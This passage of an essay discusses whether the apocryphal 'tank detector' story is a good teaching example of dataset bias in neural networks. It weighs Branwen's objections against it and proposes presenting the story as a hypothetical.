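Fraser wrote that it didn't really matter if the story was apocryphal, because it illustrated the problem perfectly. Henderson and Rothe took a similar view when they used it to introduce their software. They have a point, because the story takes only a few sentences to describe a cue that matches the label perfectly, a network that makes no errors on held-out data, and its failure on an external test. Real cases, such as the pneumonia networks that did worse at other hospitals, take much longer to explain.

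Branwen would rather drop the story. Branwen argues that the field already suffers from too much fiction, and that a legend is no evidence of how common or how serious dataset bias is. Nor does a legend help people who build diagnostic tools, because they need real faulty classifiers to test their tools on. Branwen also fears that the story makes people complacent by presenting neural networks as toys whose failures are funny and easy to spot, when a modern network may work well in every ordinary situation and then fail on an input that someone has subtly altered to cause an error.

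The worry about complacency is the strongest of these objections, though it applies mainly to the story's ending. The ending is misleading because a suspicious customer always brings new photographs and finds the fault before anyone gets hurt. The error itself is not out of date, as the COVID-19 detectors of 2020 show.

A lecturer could keep the example clear by beginning with "suppose that an army took all its tank photographs on cloudy days". This drops only the unsupported claim that it happened. Saying "this may be a legend" is also honest, but Lakra and colleagues repeated the story as fact after taking it from a page with that caveat. "Suppose" is harder to leave out when retelling the story, because the sentence no longer works as history without it.

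Dietterich's bubbles make nearly the same point as the tank story, are just as embarrassing, and suit an audience that wants a true story. But true stories can also become inaccurate when people retell them, as the husky experiment shows. Branwen jokes that in another 25 years, students may hear about a network that ecologists once trained to count wolves.
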